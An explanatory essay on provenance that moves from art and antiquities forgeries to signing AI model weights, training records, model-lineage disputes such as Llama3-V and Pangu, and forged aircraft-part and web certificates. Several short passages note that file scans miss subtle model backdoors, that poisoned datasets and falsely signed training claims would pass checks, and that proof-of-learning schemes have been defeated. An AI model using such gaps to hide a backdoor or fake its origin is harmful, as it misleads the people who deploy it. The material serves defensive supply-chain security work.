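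The pigment showed that one painting was a fake, but it was the labels that brought the others under suspicion. Ralph Jentsch, an expert on Flechtheim's gallery, judged the labels on the Campendonk to be forgeries, and investigators learned that Flechtheim had never produced such stickers. Michalska and her colleagues describe this discovery as the investigators' first red flag, whereas Artvera's puts the laboratory results first. Both may be right, since the laboratory results gave the buyer grounds to complain and the labels gave the police a way to look for more fakes.

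Once people knew that the collections were invented, the false provenance helped in the same way. The forgers had used the same story for everything, so owners could search their records for it to find suspect pictures. Uwe Wieczorek, curator of the Hilti Art Foundation in Liechtenstein, read about the case in the press and searched his holdings for anything from Jägers or Knops. He found one picture, a Derain for which the foundation had paid €4.5 million.

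In October 2011 the Cologne regional court convicted the four over 14 works, after a plea bargain. Beltracchi received six years, the longest sentence. Soon afterwards the police published a list of 53 suspected fakes, but the criminal case could use only works sold after July 2000, which ruled out most of the other 39. Christie's and Sotheby's agreed to compensate several buyers. Trasteco and Lempertz eventually settled, and Artdaily's *Amicable settlement between auction house Lempertz and buyer of false Heinrich Campendonk* reports that the buyer recovered the full amount.

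People in the trade disagreed about how the fakes could have been caught. A Dickinson spokesman said that only chemical analysis would have given a clear answer, and that nobody can do it for every work. Artvera's argued that research into the provenance and past sellers would have prevented the scandal. Each had an interest in its answer, since Dickinson had resold fakes with false papers and Artvera's was helping a client to blame the auction house.

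The evidence fully supports neither side. Artvera's points out that Lempertz had a warning as early as 1995, when the forgers offered it a picture that the archive of the artist Hans Purrmann immediately showed to be fake. According to the gallery, Lempertz went on selling pictures from the same people for years. Consulting a Flechtheim scholar would also have cost far less than the picture. But not every fake had a Flechtheim label, and a buyer who asked only about the Knops collection would have been asking about a collection no one had any record of.

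Chemical tests can also miss fakes. After the scandal, Lempertz bought an X-ray fluorescence machine, which identifies the chemical elements in paint without taking a sample. Blumenroth and colleagues used the same method on two other Beltracchi fakes and found nothing suspect. Further tests revealed artificial ageing and a modern blue pigment. Beltracchi later told a German newspaper that he could now paint pictures nobody would unmask because he had read all the scientific reports. A convicted forger's boast is weak evidence, but he did learn from the reports which of his materials had failed.

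### The Getty kouros

In September 1983 the Basel dealer Gianfranco Becchina sent the J. Paul Getty Museum a kouros, a marble statue of a standing nude youth. It was about two metres tall, in seven pieces, and apparently Greek, from about 530 BC. Its papers traced it to Jean Lauffenburger, a Geneva doctor who had supposedly owned it since 1930. The papers included copies of letters to him suggesting that Ernst Langlotz, a leading scholar of Greek sculpture, had seen it. According to Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros* (2012), more than thirty experts inspected the statue before the museum approved the purchase in January 1985, for $9.5 million.

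Marion True, the museum's curator of antiquities, later described the problems with the papers in the J. Paul Getty Museum's *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993). The museum had only photocopies, and when it asked for the originals, it learned that they had disappeared. A German specialist in typewriters and postal codes concluded that the copies were composites. The Langlotz letter was dated 1952, but the postal code in its letterhead did not exist until 1972. A second letter, dated 1955, included the number of a bank account that was not opened until 1963, as Looting Matters (2008) notes. A photocopy cannot be tested for the age of its paper or ink, but the printed details it preserved were enough to show that the dates were false.

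Exposing the letters discredited the Lauffenburger story, but the kouros could still be a modern forgery or an ancient statue that someone had recently dug up and smuggled out of its country. Either would need a false history, so the forged letters were not evidence for one over the other.

The museum therefore had to rely on evidence from the marble itself. It had bought the statue partly because a surface test appeared to show that magnesium had leached out of the marble and left a crust of calcite. Scientists believed that only centuries of natural weathering could do this. *The Anatomy of a Controversy*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a laboratory then reproduced the process, and that further tests showed the crust was calcium oxalate, not calcite. Both lichens and an acid wash can produce calcium oxalate.

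Radiocarbon dating put the age of the kouros's crust at several thousand years. But Frank Preusser of the Getty Conservation Institute reported that crusts newly made in the laboratory also dated to several thousand years, because their carbon can come from old sources.

Other evidence was better but mixed. In 1990 Jeffrey Spier, a scholar in London, found an undoubtedly fake torso that resembled the kouros, and dealers gossiped that one forger had carved both from a single block. The Getty bought the torso to compare them. They came from different blocks, probably from different quarries, and the torso had obvious power-tool marks while the kouros had none. Peter Rockwell, a sculptor who studied the statue, found that its carver had consistently used archaic methods, which a modern carver would have to retrain to use. But True noted that its details matched Greek statues made over most of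 a century, and the Greek sculptor Stelios Triantis found it hard to accept as sixth-century work.

Jerry Podany, the museum's conservator, explained that a single feature only a modern forger could have produced is enough to condemn an object, whereas evidence of age can only accumulate. Preusser told the Los Angeles Times, "You can't prove authenticity; you can prove a forgery." Podany's team tried more than 200 ways of imitating the surface and never came close to reproducing it. Norbert Baer, a conservation scientist from New York University, replied that failing to copy a surface does not prove that nobody could.

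Nineteen specialists discussed the statue at a 1992 conference in Athens and reached no consensus. For years the museum's label dated it "about 530 B.C. or modern forgery". By April 2018 the museum had moved the statue into storage. The museum's director, Timothy Potts, flatly called it a fake in a New York Times article, preserved in News Sniffer's *Five Must-See Artworks at the Renovated Getty Villa*. Days later the Los Angeles Times reported that the museum had not definitively judged it a forgery and that Potts had said only that scholarly opinion now leaned against its authenticity. Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018) quotes the passage.

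Thomas Hoving, the former Metropolitan Museum director and a fierce critic of the purchase, recalls in Artnet News' *Artful Tom, a Memoir* a legal document entitling the Getty to its money back if Becchina's provenance was inaccurate. If he described it correctly, the Getty could have undone the purchase on that basis without knowing how old the statue was.

### The Gilgamesh tablet

The Gilgamesh Dream Tablet shows how a false letter can become more credible as an object is resold. The clay tablet, from what is now Iraq, is about 15 by 13 centimetres and some 3,500 years old, and bears part of the Epic of Gilgamesh in Akkadian. In 2020 American prosecutors filed a civil case to recover it from Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops that had bought it for the Museum of the Bible in Washington. The account below follows their allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files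 Civil Action to Forfeit Rare Cuneiform Tablet* and later statements.

| Date | What happened | What supported the tablet's history |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | An American dealer bought it, still encrusted, from a Middle Eastern dealer in London and took it to the United States | Nothing |
| 2007 | The American dealer sold it with a letter placing it in a box of bronze fragments at a 1981 auction | One false letter |
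| 2007–2014 | Owners sold it several times in different countries, and the letter went with it | The letter and several real sales |
| 2014 | A London auction house told Hobby Lobby that the tablet came from the 1981 auction and sold it privately | An auction house's word |
| After the sale | Hobby Lobby gave it to the Museum of the Bible | A museum's name |

The last column grew more impressive, but no one had added evidence about 1981. The letter's story would also have been hard to disprove from an old catalogue, since an entry for a box of miscellaneous bronzes doesn't rule out a clay tablet in the box.

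The auction house's antiquities director spoke to the American dealer who had put the false record into circulation. The dealer warned that the provenance would not withstand scrutiny and should not be used in a public sale. The auction house, which the prosecutors did not name, still gave Hobby Lobby the 1981 story. When Hobby Lobby asked for more detail, and when the museum expressed discomfort with the provenance in 2017, the auction house replied that the dealer had confirmed it. It withheld both the letter and the dealer's name, so neither Hobby Lobby nor the museum could ask the dealer.

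The museum did more than most owners. Christianity Today reports that it told the Iraqi embassy it had the tablet and promised to research the provenance independently. It also cooperated with the investigation. Federal agents seized the tablet in September 2019, and Hobby Lobby consented to the forfeiture. The legal ground, according to a later U.S. Department of Justice statement, was that the tablet had been imported illegally in 2003 and 2014. Brooklyn Eagle's *Forfeiture of ancient tablet bought by Hobby Lobby approved* (2021), which gives the price as $1.6 million, reported that a federal judge approved the forfeiture in July 2021. The United States then returned the tablet to Iraq.

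The authorities could act whether or not the false letter was itself a crime. But while people believed the letter, it hid the illegal import, because an object that had been in an American auction in 1981 could not have left Iraq in the years just before 2003.

### What a chain of genuine sales adds

Almost every line in the recorded histories of Beltracchi's pictures and the Gilgamesh tablet was true. The owners existed, the prices were real, and the auction houses did sell the objects. The false part was at the beginning, and later sellers repeated it without learning anything new about it.

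A sale should reassure the next buyer only if a false history could have led the seller to stop it. Suppose that one in five objects has a false history. An auction house that accepts whatever letter comes with an object will sell those with false histories as readily as the rest, so the risk stays at 20%, even after ten such sales. An auction house that catches half of the false histories will sell 90 of every 100 objects, 10 of them with false histories, which lowers the risk to 11%. If three houses each checked the object this well, and their errors were unrelated, the risk would fall to about 3%.

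Auction houses rarely make separate checks. If the second and third houses rely on the first, the risk stays at 11%, however long the list of sales. For each line of a provenance, a buyer should ask what that person examined and whether they already knew about the previous sale. Those questions matter more than the invented figures used here. The Lhote that rose from £16,000 to $107,000 in three years had gained a Christie's sale in between, but nothing in the published account suggests that anyone had learned more about where it came from.

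### Certificates from stolen-art databases

The Art Loss Register, a company in London, searches its database of lost and stolen art for a fee and issues a certificate if it finds no match. Sellers often pass on the certificate or mention the search in a catalogue, and a buyer can easily take this as independent evidence of a clean history. The National Gallery of Australia had a clear search when it bought a bronze Shiva from the New York dealer Subhash Kapoor in 2008, but thieves had taken the statue from a temple in southern India. Australia returned it in 2014.

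The Register replies that its certificates do not promise a clean history. They state that owners do not report every theft, that illegally exported objects appear in the database only if somebody has reported them, and that the company does not guarantee provenance. The Register regards a search as one part of a buyer's research. This fairly answers the charge that the certificates are false, but not the complaint that they reassure people in cases where a search could not have revealed a problem.

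The value of a clear search depends on how the object might have gone missing. Suppose again that 20 of 100 objects are stolen. If they came from museums and homes, and the owners reported 16 of them, the search leaves 84 objects, of which 4 are stolen, and the risk drops from 20% to about 5%. If looters dug up all 20, no owner ever had a photograph or knew that anything was missing, so all 100 objects pass and the risk is still 20%. The Gilgamesh tablet would have been in that position in 2003. A newly painted forgery also passes, because nobody has lost it.

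### What each check examined

The table sorts these checks by whether the answer came from the papers, the object, or a source outside both. An expert who compares a label with a dealer's known habits, for example, starts from the papers but gets the answer from an outside source.

| Check | What supplied the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purrmann's archive, 1995 | Outside source | Exposed one fake, but by Artvera's account Lempertz kept dealing with the sellers |
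| Pigment tests on the Campendonk | The object | Showed that the picture was later than 1914 |
| Study of the Flechtheim labels | Papers, compared with an outside source | Showed that the labels were forged and led to other pictures |
| Postal code and bank account on the kouros letters | Papers, compared with outside sources | Showed that the letters were forged and left the statue's age open |
| Tests on the kouros's marble and crust | The object | Inconclusive |
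| Auction house's call to the tablet's American dealer | The person who had supplied the papers | Produced a warning that the buyer never received |
| Museum's questions to the auction house, 2017 | The seller, repeating the papers | Produced false reassurance |
| Search of a stolen-art database | Outside source | Can find only losses that somebody has reported |

Most of the checks that exposed a false record came after the buyer had paid. Trasteco had its picture tested two years after the auction, and the Getty had owned the kouros for several years before the postal code discredited its letters. The exceptions are the Purrmann archive and the call to the tablet's dealer. Both cost almost nothing and reached an auction house in time to stop a sale, but only the archive's information stopped one, and only for that one picture.

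## Signed model weights and records of training

Sellers repeated the Jägers story and the Gilgamesh letter without learning anything new about how either history began. An AI model's history also begins with what its publisher says about it. A signature ties the publisher's statement to particular files, but users can easily assume that the statement covers more than it does.

A publisher can make three separate claims about a model. The release claim is that these are the exact files it published. The training claim is that a particular training run produced the files. The data claim is that the run used the data the publisher describes. Most model signatures in use today support only the release claim.

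### How publishers sign a model

A large model usually comes as many files, including the weights in several parts, the settings, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces the model can read. If the publisher signed each file separately, a user would have to check many signatures and could still mix files from different versions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives this as the reason for signing a single list of the files' hashes.

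The signing program hashes several files at once to save time, and can hash very large files in portions. It lists the hashes in a fixed layout so that the same files always give the same list. It may also hash the list itself, which gives the whole model one short identifier that other documents can cite. The program then writes the list as an in-toto statement (in-toto is a framework for signed records of the steps in making software). The signature goes into a separate file, so the publisher does not have to change the model's format. A user who downloads only some of the files can check just those.

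*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the publisher can sign with a bare key, a company certificate or Sigstore. That choice determines the trust anchor. A Sigstore certificate expires within minutes, and a transparency log shows that the signature was made before it expired. With Sigstore, the publisher has no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who controls the publisher's login account can sign.

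CoSAI advises publishers to sign model files as soon as training ends and again on publication, because an insider could alter the files in between. It advises users to decide whose signature they will accept, then check the files after download and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory.

Before model-signing tools existed, public model sites gave users no indication that an uploaded model matched what its trainers had intended, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to CoSAI.

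CoSAI also writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a model site altering a model on its way to the user, but this is true only for users who check the signature, know whose signature to expect and reject unsigned files. A missing signature would not alert a user who also accepts unsigned models.

### Compressed copies

Many people who run models on their own computers never load the files the developer signed. They use quantized copies, in which someone, usually a third party, has stored the weights less precisely to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories in one popular format for such copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded enough about how the publisher made the copy for an outsider to repeat the quantization and compare the results.

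Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of the eight copies they tried. They used four repositories that disclosed most of what was needed and supplied two missing details themselves. If publishers recorded a few more settings, users could check many of these copies against the original.

Someone who compresses a model can sign the compressed copy, but that signature shows only who made the copy, not which model it came from. The developer's signature covers the original file, which the user does not have.

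### Records of a training run

A fuller record describes how the developer made the model. In CoSAI's standard form, such a claim states that a model came from process P with inputs I, "as attested by identity A". A similar claim can cover a property such as a test score. If a claim is false, CoSAI says users should trust its signer less in future. This works much better for a company with a reputation to lose than for a newly opened account.

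*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that organisations put every model they receive through a gate before training, adapting or deploying it. The gate checks for two sets of signed claims. The training claims identify the datasets, code, software versions, settings and type of chip, and give the start and end times of the run. The release claims cover the model's identity, its file format, any code supplied with the model, the results of security scans, and the permissions it needs. The signer ties both sets to the model's hash so that nobody can attach a good record to a different model.

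The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and logs the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so staff can ask for a safer format or a signature.

Tan and colleagues have not measured any of this. Their paper is a four-page position statement with a plan to record the delay per model, the share of quarantine notices that include instructions for fixing the problem, and the number of false alarms on clean models. The false alarms may matter most, since staff who see many of them will probably start approving exceptions by habit. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that scanning files cannot reliably find a subtle backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a rare input triggers. Because the developer signs its own training claims, a false claim with a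 valid signature would also pass.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, try to take the developer's word out of the record. Their platform produces an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the datasets, starting model, software and settings behind a trained model. Developers usually write such descriptions by hand, and nobody checks them. AIBoMGen writes the inventory itself while it trains the model:

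1. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes through the data, but cannot run any code on the platform.
2. A worker program copies these inputs into an isolated container, trains the model there and notes the software environment.
3. The worker hashes every input and output and signs an in-toto record that links them.
4. The worker writes the inventory in a standard format and signs that too.

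Anyone with the platform's public key can check the inventory, or hash a dataset or model and compare it with the record. The ban on running code is essential because a developer who could run programs on the worker could also falsify the record. The training claim now depends on trusting the platform's operator.

The inventories added little time to training. On one computer with a consumer graphics card, each took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. That is about 3% of the shortest run and under 0.2% of the longest. These were small image and table tasks, so the results are weak evidence about large language models. Hashing time grows with the size of the data. At one gigabyte a second, hashing ten terabytes would take just under three hours, still a small fraction of a training run of several weeks.

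Losing control would probably deter developers more than the cost would. AIBoMGen accepts only a few pre-approved kinds of training in TensorFlow, a Google machine-learning library, whereas leading developers write their own training code and change it often. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the platform as a proof of concept and accept that stronger guarantees mean less freedom. They suggest that secure chips could later let developers run their own code.

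They also list ways the record could fail. The platform signs everything with a single key, so anyone who obtained that key could sign false inventories. A flaw in the interface or the container could let someone bypass the recording. A poisoned dataset in the correct format would pass, because the platform checks the structure of the data but not its quality or purpose.

### What a record of data shows

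In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how cryptography and AI can be combined, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call it a misconception that recording a model's data on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. They argue that a record of provenance does not prove provenance. Even exact knowledge of the training data would not be enough to predict the model's behaviour, because the training procedure matters too.

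The same point applies to a signed inventory. If a developer publishes the hash of its training data with the description "licensed news articles", an auditor who later sees the data can confirm that it is the file the developer hashed. Until then, outsiders have only the developer's description. The hash also cannot show that the developer used no other data.

AIBoMGen does better on that last point, because the platform trains only on the inputs it has recorded. But one of those inputs may be a model trained elsewhere on unknown data. The inventory identifies that model by its hash and does not trace its history. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose linking inventories into a full line of descent as future work.

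A true and complete list of datasets can leave out what users most need to know. Researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a large public collection of images. Before that discovery, a developer could have correctly recorded LAION-5B as its training data, and nobody reading the record would have known about the abuse images. Afterward, such records would have shown which models were affected, much as the Jägers name helped owners find suspect pictures.

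Allen and colleagues describe a way to get better evidence of the source of website data. In their example, a patient gives her hospital records to a company that is training a medical model. If she uploads a copy, the company cannot tell whether she has changed it. Instead, a tool called an oracle can fetch the records through her login and prove to the company that they came from the hospital's site. The hospital does not have to change anything. The oracle rules out changes by the patient, but it cannot show that the hospital's records are correct.

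The table compares how far each scheme supports the three claims.

| Scheme | Release claim | Training claim | Data claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the list of file hashes | Yes, if the user knows whose key or account to expect | No | No |
| Repeating the compression of a quantized copy | Links the copy to the original that the developer signed | No | No |
| Training claims that the developer signs, as in Tan and colleagues | Yes | The developer's word | The developer's word |
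| AIBoMGen's inventory | Shows that the files have not changed since training | Yes, if the platform and its key are secure | Identifies the input files but not what they contain or where they came from |

### Llama3-V

Two public disputes over a model's origin show what these schemes would have contributed. In 2024 a team that included two Stanford undergraduates, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images. It drew worldwide attention for its performance, as Peng reported in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. Social media users in China then pointed out that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

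Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* reported that the two models had the same structure and configuration file. Llama3-V's ability to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts, was more telling. Liu, a member of the Tsinghua team, told Sun (2024) that the team had scanned and annotated the slips word by word and had never released the data. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as the Chinese model. Shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because a character has one correct reading but many possible wrong ones.

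Sharma and Garg apologised on 3 June 2024. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reported that they acknowledged plagiarism, but Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reported that they admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. They withdrew the model.

A signature on Llama3-V would have shown that its team had released it, which nobody doubted. CoSAI lists intellectual property protection as a benefit of signing, because a publisher that signs all its models can disown a model falsely released under its name. That would help against a forger like Myatt, who put famous names on his own work, but not against the Llama3-V team, which put its own name on other people's work.

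If Tsinghua had signed its model and logged the signature, the log would have proved that its files existed first. But comparing hashes can identify only exact copies. An inventory from a platform like AIBoMGen would have named the starting model if the team had trained there. A team that wants to hide a model's origin has no reason to train there, and its lack of an inventory would not stand out. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent model.

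### Pangu and Qwen

The second dispute, which involved no confession, concerned Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights that the Chinese company Huawei released on 30 June 2025. The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model handles each piece of text. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, alleging that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and had not trained it from scratch as claimed.

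The analysis, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, used only the published weights. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains four large grids of numbers known as attention matrices. For each matrix the authors computed the standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers are spread. Plotting that figure for every layer gives a curve. If σ(l) is the figure for layer l, they rescaled it to

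(σ(l) − mean of σ over all layers) / (standard deviation of σ over all layers)

so that only the shape of the curve mattered. They stretched the shorter curve where two models had different numbers of layers, then computed the correlation between the curves, which is 1 if the shapes are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

For Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Among models whose origin was public, the curves of an NVIDIA model hardly differed from those of the Llama model that NVIDIA had adapted. The closest parallel to the Pangu case was a small Qwen model that Alibaba had openly converted into a mixture of experts, and the curves of the two versions were still strongly similar.

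Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the allegation on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips.

The accusers also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). That line is weak evidence about the weights, because a developer can reuse another company's code and still train its own model. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports Huawei's reply that it had used some open-source code and had properly licensed and marked it, which is consistent with the copyright line.

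The correlation is harder to dismiss, but its strength as evidence depends on how often unrelated models score as high. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the same measure on a wider set of models. Models that share a starting model scored high, as HonestAGI had found. But the scores of independently trained pairs overlapped considerably with those of models from the same series, which have a common design and training method but differ in size. High scores may therefore partly reflect similar training methods. The paper promotes a rival measure, and it rescaled the scores, so its figures can't be compared directly with 0.927. They still give a reason to doubt that unrelated models in general score between 0.3 and 0.7.

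The weight of a high score as evidence depends on how often independent models also score high. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten suspected models is derived from another, and that 90% of derived models score above 0.9. If only 2% of independent models score that high, a model with a high score has an 83% chance of being derived. If 20% of them do, the chance is 33%. HonestAGI compared too few models to tell these cases apart.

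HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis during the dispute. The problem was poor organisation more than a lack of evidence, since the method needs only the two published models and a short calculation.

The tool modelDNA is meant to make checks of a model's parentage routine. It reads a sample of a model's weights and combines four kinds of comparison. It gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear, because its developers regard a false accusation as the worst error. On 15 real models with documented parents, it found the right parent in all 13 cases where one was on its list and raised no false alarm in 107 other comparisons. That result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. The tool also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains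 a model on another model's outputs without copying its weights.

A signature from Huawei would have proved only that Huawei had published Pangu, which was not in dispute. A training record signed by Huawei would have been only a more formal version of the company's denial. An outside observer could have settled the matter by recording whether training began from random weights or from an existing model, but would have had to be there from the first day.

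### Proving a run from its saved stages

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers explored whether a developer could prove the training claim afterwards, without an observer. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme called proof of learning. It uses checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training in case the computer fails. The developer keeps the checkpoints and a record of the data and settings used between each pair. A checker picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each with the same data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

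The result will rarely match the saved one exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently and do not always add them in the same order. The checker therefore accepts any result within a set distance of the saved one.

The approach is attractive because checking takes much less computation than training. If a run has 1,000 intervals, repeating 20 of them takes about 2% of the original computation. Suppose that 50 of the intervals are false and that a false interval always fails the check. Each random pick then has a 95% chance of landing on a true interval, so 20 picks miss every false one about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and 60 picks about 5% of the time. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud extended the approach to test whether the checkpoints fit the data that the developer says it used.

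Replay's weak point is the assumption that a false interval always fails, and researchers have defeated published proofs of this kind. A successful replay is therefore evidence that the checkpoints are consistent with the developer's account, but it does not prove that the training happened that way. The evidence is stronger if the developer logged a hash of each checkpoint during training, since checkpoints that nobody else knew about at the time could have been made up later.

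Allen and colleagues are more pessimistic about repeating a run, arguing that the randomness in most training makes it infeasible, even in principle, to verify a model's weights against a description of how the developer trained it. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a developer can fix and record the random choices and limit the differences between chips. But it fairly describes most large runs today, which spread the work over many chips and do not aim for exact repetition. Allen and colleagues also note that two models can have similar weights and still behave differently, which is a problem for any check that accepts near matches.

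Newer research tries to prove the training computation itself with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The survey traces this use of the proofs to Garg and colleagues, who also measured which parts of training take the most work to prove. A later system, Kaizen, combines the proofs for many training steps so that the method can work on more than toy examples.

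Another system, ZkAudit, comes closer to proving the claim about training data. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data and receive answers with proofs, without seeing the data. In principle, an author could use this to learn whether a particular book was in the dataset.

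These systems are prototypes. Allen and colleagues list as an open question which statements about modern training anyone can feasibly prove, since training involves randomness and runs on many machines. A proof would also cover only the dataset the developer committed to. It could show that a certain book was in the dataset, but not whether the developer obtained the book lawfully.

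## Certifying authorities that were deceived or broken into

A user who accepts a record from an outside issuer, such as a training platform's inventory, relies on that issuer to check the facts and guard its keys. Airlines and web browsers have depended on approved issuers for decades. In that time, a dealer forged an issuer's certificates, an intruder took over an issuer's systems, and a large issuer neglected its own rules.

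### AOG Technics

A mechanic may not fit an aircraft part without papers. In *R v Jose Zamora*, the sentencing judge, Picken (2026), explained that an approved inspector checks each new part before it ships and issues an Authorised Release Certificate, which describes the part and names the manufacturer and the inspector. The manufacturer must keep a copy, and each certificate has its own tracking number, so a buyer can ask whether a certificate is real.

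AOG Technics was a London parts broker that Jose Zamora ran from his home in Surrey. It mostly sold parts for the CFM56, an engine that powers Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. CFM International, a joint venture between Safran and GE, makes the engine. Manufacturers and repair shops need official approval, but *Aircraft Parts Fraud* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes AOG as a small broker with no mandatory certification or special licence.

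Between January 2019 and July 2023 AOG sold 60,234 parts with false release certificates for about £6.9 million, 90% of its revenue. Investigators found only 197 false certificates on Zamora's devices, because one certificate could cover many parts and he reused some for several sales. He began by altering genuine certificates that an employee of the Portuguese airline TAP had emailed to him, and later made his own. He also forged papers to show that AOG had bought the parts directly from Safran. AOG's payroll consisted of Zamora, his wife, her brother and the family's nanny, but customers received emails from a "Quality Director" called David Stevens and other staff who apparently did not exist.

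The parts were mostly small items such as bolts, seals and washers. They sold for about £115 each on average, but TAP paid an average of only £35 for the 34,372 it bought that came with forged Safran or GE papers. Few buyers would call a manufacturer about a £35 part, just as few in the art trade checked the history of the cheaper pictures that Drewe sold.

The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* says that an airline exposed the scheme by asking Safran whether an AOG part was authentic. In Picken's fuller account, the discovery owed more to luck. From February to June 2023, TAP and CFM were discussing the correct configuration of a type of damper. TAP mentioned that it also had new ones from AOG, with a Safran certificate, and passed on the details. Safran answered that the person who supposedly signed the certificate did not work there.

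TAP then wrote to Zamora. "David Stevens" replied that it was "imperative" for TAP to return the parts so that his team could inspect them. TAP kept them in quarantine, which preserved the evidence. On 4 August, about six weeks after TAP's question, European and British regulators told the industry to search its records for parts that had come from AOG, directly or through others. The owner of each part was to contact the organisation named on its certificate.

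By then the parts had spread well beyond AOG's 50 defrauded customers. American Airlines never bought from AOG, but found AOG parts in 28 engines because its suppliers had passed on the false papers. Insurance Journal's *Jet Engine Maker CFM Says Suspect Parts Reached its Own Repair Shops* (2023) reported that even the engine's manufacturer had received some. The known number of affected engines rose from 96 in September 2023 to 145 in late October, after a court ordered AOG to hand over its records. Insurance Journal's *GE, Safran Find Bogus Parts on More Jet Engines in AOG Probe* (2023) reported that operators had already taken more than half of the 145 out of service. The 145 were less than 1% of the roughly 22,600 CFM56 engines in use worldwide.

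Zamora said he had believed all the parts were airworthy. Picken held that nobody could know, because no approved inspector had vouched for them. Insurance Journal's reports from October 2023 mention no safety incidents. As with Crowley's statuettes, the false papers did not prove that the parts were bad. But aviation rules treat an unverified part as unusable, so airlines had to ground aircraft and replace the parts. The Serious Fraud Office estimated that just some of the affected companies lost £39.3 million, more than five times what AOG had earned from the forgeries.

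Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. In February 2026 Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and barred him from running a company for eight years. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures conviction in international aircraft fraud* (2025) noted that a Portuguese investigation was still open. Fortune (2023) quoted Safran's chief executive, who found it odd that a "phantom company" could sell spare parts with forged papers.

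### DigiNotar

Safran's inspectors did nothing wrong, and the company could disown the forgeries as soon as it saw them. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had a much worse problem because its own systems had produced the false certificates.

A browser accepts a web certificate from any authority on its list, and in 2011 almost any of those authorities could vouch for almost any website. A DigiNotar certificate in Google's name would therefore work even if Google was not a DigiNotar customer. Anyone who held one could pose as Google to visitors whose traffic they could redirect.

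The security firm Fox-IT investigated the DigiNotar breach for the Dutch government. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first false certificate to 10 July 2011. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was probably incomplete. Its interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists the names on them, including Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA. Of the certificates, 187 carried the names of other certificate authorities.

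DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, once an automatic test that had been out of order was working again. The test compared the certificates DigiNotar's systems had issued with its office records, and the two did not match. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find and hired an outside firm to investigate, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident. They missed at least one certificate for Google, which did not appear in their records.

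Someone used that certificate in August to intercept traffic between Google and users who were almost all in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses that had encountered it, about 95% of them Iranian. The number of people is less certain, because several people can share an address, one person can use several addresses, and some older browsers left no trace in the data.

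On 28 August a Gmail user posted on a Google help forum that Chrome had blocked the site with a warning. The certificate carried a valid DigiNotar signature, so any other browser that relied on the standard check would have accepted it, but it failed an additional check that Google had built into Chrome for its own websites. Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) credits the discovery to this user's report. Others soon reported similar warnings, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

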